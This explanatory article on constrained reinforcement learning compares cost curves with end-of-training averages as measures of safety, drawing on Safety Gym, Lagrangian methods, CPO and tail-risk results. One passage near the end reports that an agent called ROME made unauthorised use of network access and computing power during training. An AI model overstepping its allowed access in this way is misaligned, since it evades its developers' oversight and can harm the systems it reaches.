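# Cost curves and final averages: measuring safety during training in constrained reinforcement learning

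## Constrained reinforcement learning and the record of a training run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures progress on the task. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, now usually a neural network, and training gradually changes the policy to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events such as collisions, and sets a limit on it.

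A single training run can produce millions of these costs, so researchers condense them, usually into a plot of cost over the course of training or an average over the final part. The two can give very different impressions of the same run, because a robot that crashed constantly for the first half of training may well finish with the same average as one that hardly crashed at all.

### The training loop

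*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that most algorithms in this field share. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps while the software stores every state, action and reward (and, in the constrained case, every cost). An optimiser then uses this batch to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The agent collects a new batch with the updated policy, and the loop repeats.

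Two units of time matter here. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state to an end. An epoch is one batch of episodes followed by an update of the policy. (Schulman and colleagues use "epoch" for something else, a pass of the optimiser over a batch it already has, and both uses are common.)

The agent starts training with random network parameters, so its actions are close to random and it has not learned to avoid collisions. It begins to learn this only after a batch includes some collisions and an update makes the actions that caused them less likely. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm may flail about, and it could hit anyone working nearby.

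One bad experience is also not enough to make the agent safe. The policy keeps some randomness so that the agent can discover better behaviour, and each improvement at the task can bring the agent into new situations. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm with no model of its environment and no stored experience can learn about unsafe events only from its latest batch, so it can keep learning about them only if they keep happening. This difficulty is usually called the safe exploration problem.

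### Reward, cost and limit

One way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. A designer can raise the fine, but cannot work out beforehand what collision rate a given fine will produce.

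The right penalty can also lie in a narrow range. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses how much cost is acceptable, and the algorithm has to find a trade-off that meets that limit.

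The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Ray and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, and a reward function. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit $d$. Write $\pi$ for a policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, and $T$ for the last step of an episode. Then

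$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that could occur if the agent followed $\pi$, each weighted by its probability. The problem is to

$$\text{maximise } J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit. Achiam and colleagues discount both quantities, which gives later steps less weight. Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted sums above, which are easier to interpret. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, $J_c$ is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode.

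The constraint applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth has $J_c = 20$ and counts as safe under a limit of 25. Some stricter versions limit the probability of a high-cost episode, for example, but the benchmarks discussed here use the average.

The constraint also applies only to the policy offered as a solution, and places no condition on the hundreds of policies that the agent runs during training. Ray and colleagues write that the CMDP framework does not by itself describe how to keep exploration within the constraint or how to evaluate whether an algorithm has done so. In their view, the field had no agreed method for that evaluation.

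### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of environments with three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each robot can be given three tasks, which are moving to a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained levels of difficulty, making 18 environments, and there are nine more versions without hazards for debugging.

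PointGoal1 is among the simplest environments. The Point robot has one actuator for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. It earns reward for every bit of progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves to a new random place. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page of the project that now maintains these tasks, lists eight hazards scattered around the scene. The hazards are circles on the ground with no physical substance, so the robot can drive across them, and that will often be the shortest way to the goal. Each step inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1, and every other step incurs a cost of 0. The scene also contains a vase, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost.

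An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25, so a robot can spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards, on average, and still meet the limit. The software generates a new layout at the start of each episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route, and the cost of the same policy varies from one episode to the next.

### Algorithms with and without a constraint

Two algorithms that appear throughout the literature do not take cost into account. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm of the same name (TRPO), which looks for a policy with higher reward but limits how far each update can move the action probabilities, because a large update based on a limited batch can ruin a policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, gets a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive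 to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in one update. Safety benchmarks use both algorithms as a reference for how much cost an agent incurs when its training does not constrain cost.

Lagrangian methods add an adjustable fine to such an algorithm. The agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes as training goes on. In the version that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison, the rule is

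$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy at update $k$ and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the limit is 25. An average cost of 60 in the latest batch raises the fine by 0.35, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are PPO and TRPO with a multiplier of this kind.

The penalty rises only after the cost has been too high, so violations during training are expected, and Achiam and colleagues note that the method guarantees a constraint-satisfying policy only once it has converged. Starting with a high penalty is not an easy fix, because it can slow learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this tradeoff: a penalty multiplier that is too small lets the agent break the constraint while learning, and one that is too large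 at the outset slows learning down. The cost also tends to oscillate around the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) set out to damp these oscillations in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still aims to reduce them.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to satisfy the constraint at every update. It considers only policies close to the current one, uses the latest batch to estimate each one's reward and cost, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. It computes the multiplier from scratch at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts the previous one. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy would meet it, CPO ignores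 reward for one update and changes the policy only to reduce cost.

Achiam and colleagues promise only near-constraint satisfaction for CPO in their abstract, and their bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by some amount after any update. In places, though, they write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, and the 2025 survey says that it ensures each update is safe. The practical algorithm adds further approximations, which seem to matter on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to fully satisfy the limit there in virtually all the environments, while the Lagrangian methods more or less reliably satisfied it by the end of training. This contradicted the 2017 results, although Ray and colleagues left out the original CPO's learned failure predictor, which gave it a safety margin, and warned that they had not tuned any of the algorithms to its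 best.

### From ten million costs to one number

Safety-Gymnasium returns the reward and the cost as separate values after every action. The record of a run therefore begins as a list with one cost per step. In PointGoal1, each cost is either zero or one.

Logging code, such as the example in the documentation of Safe Policy Optimization, a library of constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, first sums the cost over each episode and records the total as the episodic cost. The episodic costs are then averaged over all the episodes in an epoch. In a sample log from OmniSafe, another such library, epoch 25 has an episodic cost of 24.56, an episode length of 1,000, and an episodic return (the summed reward) of 13.24. With a limit of 25, that epoch narrowly passes. The average doesn't show whether every episode had a cost of about 25, or most had no cost and a few had a cost of more than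 100.

For the Point and Car robots, Ray and colleagues trained for ten million steps in batches of 30,000. One run yields ten million costs, which are summed into 10,000 episodic costs and then averaged into about 333 epoch values. They ran each algorithm three times per environment with different seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines the initial network and the chance events of the run. Results can vary considerably between seeds, so researchers usually average over them as well. To compare algorithms overall, Ray and colleagues then rescaled the results of each environment and averaged across all 18. Including the Doggo runs, which needed a hundred million steps each, each algorithm took about 2.2 billion steps. The main results table gives a single figure for each algorithm's constraint violation at the end of training, on a scale where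 0 means no violation and 1 means as much as unconstrained PPO. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.026 and CPO scored 0.593.

### The curve and the final average

The cost curve averages cost only within each epoch. It plots each epoch's average episodic cost against the number of steps taken so far, usually with a horizontal line at the limit, so a reader can see when the cost was above the limit and by how much. Ray and colleagues show these curves for all 18 environments, next to curves of return and of cost rate (the total cost so far divided by the total number of steps so far).

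The final average keeps only the end of the curve, in the form of the mean cost of the last policy or of the last few epochs. Tables of this kind are easy to compare and take up little room. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the paper behind the maintained successor to Safety Gym, fill theirs with final costs divided by the limit, so that anything above 1.00 is a violation. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page, offers both training curves and a table. For PointGoal1, after ten million steps and with a limit of 25, the table includes these averages:

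| Algorithm | Final return | Final episodic cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25.44 | 55.72 |
| TRPO | 27.20 | 45.88 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.96 | 25.80 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.51 | 22.98 |
| CPO | 20.46 | 28.84 |

The constrained algorithms give up return and end near the limit, and only TRPO-Lagrangian, of the five, ends below it. These figures don't measure how many hazards the robot entered during the ten million steps before that.

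Whether algorithms are scored over all of training or only at the end can change which one wins, even when reward is the only concern. In the paper that introduced PPO, Schulman and colleagues compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games and scored the same runs both ways. PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18 by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO won 19 by average reward over the last 100 episodes. Schulman and colleagues explain that the first score favours fast learning and the second favours final performance. If cost is averaged over only the last episodes, the score leaves out every hazard the robot drove through while its policy was still poor.

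## When the constraint must hold, and why harm during training counts

Whether those early hazards count against an agent depends on what "satisfying the constraint" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least four ways. A robot that spent most of its training inside hazards can satisfy the constraint in the loosest sense, while entering one hazard for a single step violates it in the strictest.

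### Four readings of one limit

Suppose a run has $N$ epochs of equal length and the agent follows policy $\pi_n$ in epoch $n$. Let $C_m$ be the total cost of the $m$-th of the run's $M$ training episodes, and let $c_{m,t}$ be the cost at step $t$ of that episode.

Under the final-policy reading, only the last policy has to meet the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_N) \le d.$$

Under the average-episode reading, the average cost of all the training episodes has to meet it, a condition that Ray and colleagues check by way of the cost rate:

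$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} C_m \le d.$$

Under the every-policy reading, each policy that the agent runs has to meet the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 1, \dots, N.$$

The every-step reading does away with averages. Each step has a threshold $\xi$, and the cost must stay within it with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(c_{m,t} \le \xi\right) = 1 \quad \text{for every episode } m \text{ and step } t.$$

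If an unsafe step costs 1 and $\xi$ is 0, the agent may never take an unsafe step, even in its first episode.

The invented cost patterns below show that a run can meet one of these conditions while violating another. Each run lasts ten epochs, with an episodic limit of 25 and a per-step threshold of 0.

| Expected episodic cost | Final policy | Average episode | Every policy | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
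| 100 for five epochs, then 10 for five | met | broken | broken | broken |
| 70 for two epochs, then 5 for eight | met | met | broken | broken |
| 20 in all ten epochs | met | met | met | broken |
| 5 for nine epochs, then 40 in the last | broken | met | broken | broken |

In the top row, the average episode cost is 55, although the last policy is well within the limit. In the next row, the average is 18, although two of the policies have costs almost three times the limit. A steady cost of 20 passes every test except the every-step test, because the robot spends 20 steps of each episode in hazards. In the bottom row, the average is 8.5 but the final policy fails, so a good training average does not guarantee a safe final policy.

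If every policy meets the limit, the final policy does too, and so does the average cost per episode, apart from random variation in sampling. The every-step condition implies the others when the threshold is zero, but not always when costs are graded. A threshold of $\xi$ per step allows a total cost of $1{,}000\,\xi$ in a 1,000-step episode, so it guarantees an episodic cost of at most 25 only if $\xi$ is 0.025 or less.

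The every-policy condition is also hard to check, because nobody can observe $J_c(\pi_n)$ directly. A batch of 30,000 steps in PointGoal1 contains only 30 episodes. The policy from the previous section, which has a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten, meets the limit of 25. But four bad episodes in a batch push the epoch's average above the limit, and about 35% of batches contain at least four. An epoch above the limit on a cost curve is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the policy broke the constraint.

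### What the limit applies to, and when

A policy that meets the limit on average can still far exceed it in some episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, earning 1 unit of reward and doing 1 unit of damage, or go right, which ends both the reward and the damage. If the limit on expected damage is 5, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage averages 5, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5 and roughly one in fifteen reaches 15 or more. Under a hard limit of 5 per episode, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times and then right, which earns the same average return and never does more than 5 units of damage.

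*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common kinds of constraint, ranging from a limit on expected total cost to a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. One kind limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, so an agent that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode will avoid unsafe states entirely in at least 95% of episodes. An average limit of 25 unsafe steps gives no such guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point more generally. With a well-chosen cost function, a limit on total cost can imply a limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent.

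Wachi and colleagues write all seven constraints in the form $f(\pi) \le 0$, which is a condition on a single policy. The CMDP doesn't specify whether this condition applies only to the final policy or to every policy during training, so the designer has to decide.

Researchers who want safety during training therefore add it as a separate requirement. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) specifies constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual CMDP problem and then add the every-policy condition. A constraint on every step may still allow violations during training. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limit the mean cost of each decision, but they allow violations while the agent explores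 and try to keep the total violation small.

Some apparent disagreements about algorithms probably come from this ambiguity. Vignola and colleagues list CPO among the methods that are safe only at convergence, but the 2025 survey discussed earlier describes it as producing a safe policy after each update. A reader who sees only "satisfies the constraint" cannot tell which kind of safety a paper is reporting.

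### Why training costs should count

The case for measuring safety during training assumes that an agent's actions in training have real effects, that later good behaviour does not undo them, and that the limit is partly meant to protect anyone exposed to the agent while it learns. If all three are true, a collision in the first epoch matters as much as one in the last, but the final average leaves out the earlier one.

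In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning to control industrial plants, and asked how an agent could explore on a production plant without damaging it. In their view, earlier work on risk either assumed that the designer already knew how the system behaved or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited research agenda, contrasts an agent exploring an Atari game, which can at worst lose some points, with a robot helicopter, which can crash into the ground. Ray and colleagues also include harms other than physical damage, such as misleading answers to medical questions and harmful content that a recommender system shows its users.

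OpenAI concedes that a barrier or an automatic shutdown would make the factory arm harmless to the people around it. Similarly, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a helicopter with a hard-coded rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when there are only a few possible failures and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Where a barrier does work, a cost of 1 for swinging the arm through a space where someone might have stood no longer represents any risk to a person, so a large total cost during training may be acceptable.

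The premise that later good behaviour does not undo earlier harm is most persuasive when the damage is permanent. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash. They also object that constrained criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

Damage can also become unavoidable before it happens. Hans and colleagues built a test problem based on a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but also more "humming", a vibration that can wreck the machine. The controller can change the fuel level by only 0.05 per step, and each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, though the humming never falls below a small minimum. If the controller starts at a fuel level of 0.95 and cuts the fuel at every step, the humming will still grow more than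 17-fold before it stops rising. Many states therefore have an acceptable current reward even though no action can prevent the damage that follows.

The agent in that study learned without making a damaging transition in either experiment. It took only actions that it estimated to be safe, and handed over to a backup controller whenever it reached unfamiliar states. The policies trained on its data earned average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, against an optimum of 1.166. The problem was easy, with two state variables and three actions, and the agent had help from either an existing safe controller or a teacher's demonstration. García and Fernández argue that high-risk environments always require some outside knowledge of this kind.

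For some costs, however, later behaviour does compensate. If the cost is energy, or wear on a part with a known lifetime, a careful month can make up for a wasteful one, so the average-episode reading is the natural choice. But the cost signal can make harm look more reversible than it is. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) have a simulated robot arm work around a coffee mug and set the cost to the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug on its side has a cost of 90. In principle the arm can bring the cost back to zero by standing the mug up again, but with a real mug the coffee would already have spilled.

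### Whom the limit protects

It is less obvious that a limit should protect people exposed during training in the same way as those exposed afterwards. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting constraints during "the learning and/or deployment processes", which leaves open whether the constraints must hold during training. But *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, defines safe exploration as respecting constraints both in normal operation and during the initial learning period. Ray and colleagues similarly say that constrained reinforcement learning usually aims to satisfy the constraints throughout training and at test time, and they recommend measures that cover all of the agent's actual experience, not only separate test episodes.

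A designer could reasonably set one limit for engineers on a closed test track and another for pedestrians on a public road. The engineers have training, protective equipment and a stop button, and the pedestrians have none of these, so a limit that is right for one group may be too strict or too loose for the other. The usual benchmark limit of 25 can't determine either limit, because researchers chose it for an experiment in which nobody could get hurt.

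The amount of use after training matters too. Suppose a robot averages 60 unsafe steps per episode over 10,000 training episodes, and 25 per episode after its policy is fixed. If a company then uses that policy in a fleet for a million episodes, training accounts for about 2% of all the unsafe steps, and the final average is by far the more important number. If a single robot learns for 10,000 episodes and then works for another 10,000, training accounts for about 70%. The final average is therefore a much better summary for some projects than for others, although neither calculation makes harm in training acceptable.

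### What the curve is good for in a simulator

Most experiments in this field take place in simulators, where the premise about real effects is false. Ray and colleagues say that dangerous exploration is usually not a concern when all training happens in a simulator. Early crashes may even be useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests letting an agent learn about danger in simulation so that it can explore more cautiously in the real world. A developer who intends to train in simulation, freeze the policy and then install it has good reason to care about the final policy's cost, but little reason to care how many virtual hazards the robot drove through during training. Ranking algorithms by training cost would be a mistake for that purpose, because it could favour a cautious learner with a worse final policy.

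The cost curve is still useful to this developer because it shows whether the final policy is typical of the ones just before it. Suppose the cost swings between 10 and 50 every few epochs, as it may under a Lagrangian method. The average over one full swing might be 30, but the installed policy could have a cost of 10 or 50 depending on when training stopped. A developer who sees the swings in the curve can train for longer, damp the oscillation or go back to an earlier policy. If they choose the earlier policy with the lowest cost, they should test it again on fresh episodes, because the lowest of several hundred noisy epoch averages is likely to be partly luck.

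Training cost matters much more when the learning method itself will run on hardware. The simulation is then a rehearsal, and the number of unsafe events during learning is one of its main results. Hans and colleagues ran their gas turbine study for this purpose and hoped to follow it with a test on a real plant. Ray and colleagues included training cost in an entirely simulated benchmark for the same reason. They expected researchers to move towards training in the real world because complex settings, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate. The absolute numbers are unlikely to carry over, since a simulated hazard is only a stand-in for a real one, but if a method breaks the limit for half of a simulated run, that result gives no reason to expect better on a real robot.

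### Learning without a final policy

Some agents are never supposed to stop learning. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that has to adapt to new terrain, changing weather and the wear of its own parts, and they call transient violations during such adaptation unacceptable. Such an agent has no $\pi_N$, so the final-policy reading cannot apply. Applying it instead to the last policy in each task would miss the jump in cost that often comes just after the task changes, because the average is taken before the change.

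Coursey and colleagues observed this in simulation. In one of their benchmarks, the robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks, with the mug in the way throughout. Each task lasts two million steps. CPO's cost spiked both times the arm moved on to the button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. They conclude that the agent had forgotten how to respect the constraint. To suit this setting, they measure reward over the last 20 episodes of each task but add up cost over all of the agent's training on it.

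Their results also show why training cost is hard to interpret without a measure of success. A Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier had the lowest total cost on the robot-arm tasks, about 18,000 per task, but completed only 1% of its attempts. CPO had a total cost of about 69,000 per task and completed 85%. Safe EWC, the researchers' own method, subtracts cost from reward and resists changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks. It avoided the spikes and had a total cost of about 25,000, but completed 14% of attempts. The spread across seeds and tasks was roughly as large as these averages, or larger, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The study also models safety as a soft constraint that has to hold on average, which is a weaker standard than its remark about unacceptable transient violations suggests.

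### Training outside the simulator

The shift that Ray and colleagues predicted in 2019 has only partly happened. Vignola and colleagues write in 2026 that reinforcement learning is still largely confined to problems with an accurate simulator or high-quality demonstrations, because it needs large amounts of data and is difficult to keep safe. Their method, which is meant to change this, learns a model of how the robot moves, draws several plausible versions of that model, and allows only policies that meet the cost limit in all of them. As the robot collects data, the versions come to agree, and the method can permit more ambitious behaviour. Vignola and colleagues tested it in simulation and then on real robotic hardware, where they report that it learned safely. When a robot learns on real hardware, the cost curve records physical events, and the researchers set out to meet the every-policy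 condition.

Language-model agents can also affect the real world during training, because they run code and use tools on computers connected to other systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's agent ROME, says that the agent made unauthorised use of network access and computing power during reinforcement learning, and that its developers found out from security alerts rather than from their training curves. This is the developers' own account of a single project, so it does not show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that training can have real effects even when developers believe a sandbox contains the agent. The developers had not anticipated the behaviour, and a cost curve can include only the kinds of event that someone thought to count beforehand.

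## What an end-of-training average computes and what it leaves out

The final average estimates how much cost the finished policy will incur per episode, and computing it usually takes several rounds of averaging.

### Five layers

Suppose a study covers $I$ tasks and trains $S$ seeds on each. Every run has $N$ epochs of $E$ episodes, and $c_{i,s,n,e,t}$ is the cost at step $t$ of episode $e$ in epoch $n$, for task $i$ and seed $s$. The final average over the last $K$ epochs is

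$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=N-K+1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_{i,s,n,e,t}.$$

The innermost sum is the episodic cost, which equals the mean cost per step times the length of the episode. The other four layers are plain means. Many papers skip the outermost mean and print a row for each task. Some researchers replace the training episodes with separate test episodes of the last policy, so $K = 1$.

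Each layer of averaging or summing discards information. The sum over steps gives the same score to a robot that clips 20 hazards for one step each and a robot that stays in a single hazard for 20 steps. The mean over episodes doesn't distinguish a steady policy from an erratic one with the same average. The mean over epochs ignores the order of the last $K$ epochs and excludes all earlier ones. The mean over seeds combines policies that may behave quite differently, although a developer will deploy only one of them.

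When costs are averaged over tasks, a low cost on one task can cancel a violation on another. Ji and colleagues score each algorithm by dividing its mean reward on ten tasks by its mean cost, with cost expressed as a fraction of the limit. Their PPO-Lagrangian has the best ratio, 0.64, and a mean cost of 0.69 of the limit, but it exceeded the limit on three of the ten tasks, including PointGoal1, where it was 50% over.

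### What the average estimates

With $K = 1$ and fresh test episodes, the average for a single run is an unbiased estimate of $J_c(\pi_N)$, the expected cost of the policy the developer will install. When costs are uneven, the accuracy of this estimate depends heavily on the number of test episodes. The policy from the first section costs 200 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest, so its expected cost is 20. Ten test episodes will give an average of 0 about 35% of the time, and an average of 40 or more about 26% of the time. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, averages over 128 test episodes. Even then, this policy's average would exceed a limit of 25 about one time in seven.

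Averaging over the last few training epochs provides more episodes without running extra ones, but they come from several versions of the policy. If the policy has almost stopped changing, the differences between versions matter little. Training episodes also include the random exploration that the agent uses to learn, which a developer may switch off before deploying the policy.

### Four runs that finish level

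The four invented runs below all have a limit of 25 and last 100 epochs. Each epoch has ten episodes of 1,000 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, every episode within an epoch has the same cost.

| Run | Epochs 1–20 | Epochs 21–45 | Epochs 46–90 | Epochs 91–100 | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 40 and 0 alternately | 40 and 0 alternately | 40 and 0 alternately | 20 | 20 |
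| D | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Run A never breaks the limit. In run B, the robot spends a fifth of its time in hazards for the first 20 epochs, a total of 40,000 unsafe steps, and then behaves exactly as in run A. Run C alternates between violation and perfect safety for most of training, like a Lagrangian method whose multiplier responds too strongly. Run D starts with a long violation, followed by an equally long period of zero cost.

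The average over the last ten epochs is exactly 20 in every run, so all four pass. This is the right result for a developer who trained the policy in a simulator and will install the last version, because the last policies are equally good. But run B was much worse than run A for someone who stood near the robot while it learned.

A longer window doesn't reliably help. D averages 10 over the last 20 epochs and 4 over the last 50, while A, B and C still average 20 over both. The longer window makes D look like the safest of the four runs because it includes the cost-free period but not the 45 epochs of violation before it.

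### Rare costly episodes

So far every episode in an epoch has had the same cost, but the costs of real policies vary much more between episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure the bad episodes using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which in their study is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. The policy above that costs 200 in one episode out of ten has a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 200.

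In one evaluation, each final policy from five standard algorithms ran for 100 test episodes on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, CPO's mean cost was 19, which is within the limit, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. The other 90% therefore averaged only about 6, and the worst 10% accounted for almost three quarters of all the unsafe steps.

TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 47 on the same task, and its worst tenth of episodes averaged 110. It looks much worse than CPO by the final average but somewhat better by the worst tenth. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CPO's return was only 2.9, against 25.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so CPO probably kept its mean cost down partly by doing little of the task. The figures also come from three training runs per algorithm, with only ten episodes per run in the worst tenth.

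The training rule partly explains the result. A Lagrangian multiplier rises or falls according to the average cost, so it adjusts in the same way for a policy with a cost of 20 in every episode as for one with a cost of 200 in every tenth episode and zero in the rest. Tetteh and Fleming tried stricter and tail-aware constraints on PointGoal1, but none of the 17 configurations they plotted brought the cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while that cost stayed above about 130. On two simulated locomotion tasks, however, several methods, including Lagrangian methods with a lower internal limit, brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept their return.

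Tetteh and Fleming chose to hold the worst tenth of episodes to 25, which a CMDP does not require. Whether this is the right criterion depends on the harm. The mean is probably enough for tyre wear, but clearly not if the robot spent those 139 unsafe steps, over a tenth of the episode, pressing against someone.

### Seeds that disagree

Suppose five seeds finish with costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 80. The mean is 20, which is within the limit, but a developer who installs one of the five policies at random has a one-in-five chance of getting one whose cost is more than three times the limit.

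Splits like this do occur. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), five runs of one method on a task called FormulaOne had a mean test cost of 22.06, but only three of the five were within the budget. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see the split. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) also tabulates how many of five seeds finished within the budget. However, such a count treats a small overrun the same as a large one. One of the seeds that failed in that paper had a cost of 10.9 against a budget of 10.

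Some summaries make an unsafe seed even harder to notice. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports interquartile means, which average the middle half of the values and drop the rest. This sensibly stops one lucky run from inflating an algorithm's reward, but with safety, the outlier may be the most important value. For the five costs above, the interquartile mean would drop the 80 and give 5.

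Using few seeds also makes the mean unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. Averaged over reward and cost, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. At 40%, the interval around a mean cost of 20 would run from 12 to 28, with the limit inside it. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A small spread across three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a fourth would behave similarly.

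### Stopping at a low point

The final average also depends on when training stops. The previous section described a cost that swings between 10 and 50. If the swing is smooth and takes 40 epochs from one peak to the next, a ten-epoch average centred on the lowest point is about 12. A researcher who trained for another 20 epochs would report about 48.

A fast swing causes a different problem, because the average can be far from the last policy's cost. If run C had stopped at epoch 89, its ten-epoch average would still have been 20, but its last policy would have had a cost of 40. One epoch later, the average would have been the same and the last policy would have had a cost of zero. Averaging over seeds has a similar effect. Different runs are unlikely to rise and fall together, so their mean cost may be near the middle of the range while every individual policy's cost is well above or below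 it.

How much the final average depends on the stopping point varies between algorithms. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above or far below the limit more often during training than CPO's, and that a damped multiplier reduced the time spent far above it. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a set of 16 simulated environments, Gronauer (2022) found that the swings in cost grew when he changed the optimiser that updates the multiplier. A seemingly minor setting can therefore also affect how much the stopping point matters.

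### What benchmarks and papers report

Final averages dominate the main results of the large benchmarks, but most of them also publish something about training.

Gronauer is the most explicit about leaving training out. He measures safety "at convergence", disregards earlier violations, and treats safe exploration as out of scope, although he does print cost curves. For each constrained algorithm on each task, he trained nine combinations of settings with four seeds each and reported only the combination with the best return among those that met the limit. If none did, he reported the one with the smallest violation. The table therefore shows what a well-tuned algorithm can achieve and leaves out the other 32 runs, which would also have caused harm on a physical robot.

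In *GUARD*, a benchmark with 72 predefined test suites, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the target cost to zero and report reward, final cost and cost rate, which covers the whole of training. In their summary charts, they divide each figure by TRPO's. A cost score of 0.2 therefore means a fifth of the cost of TRPO, which ignores safety, and is still a violation because the target is zero. They conclude that CPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely reach zero cost.

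| Source | Main final figure | Information about training |
|---|---|---|
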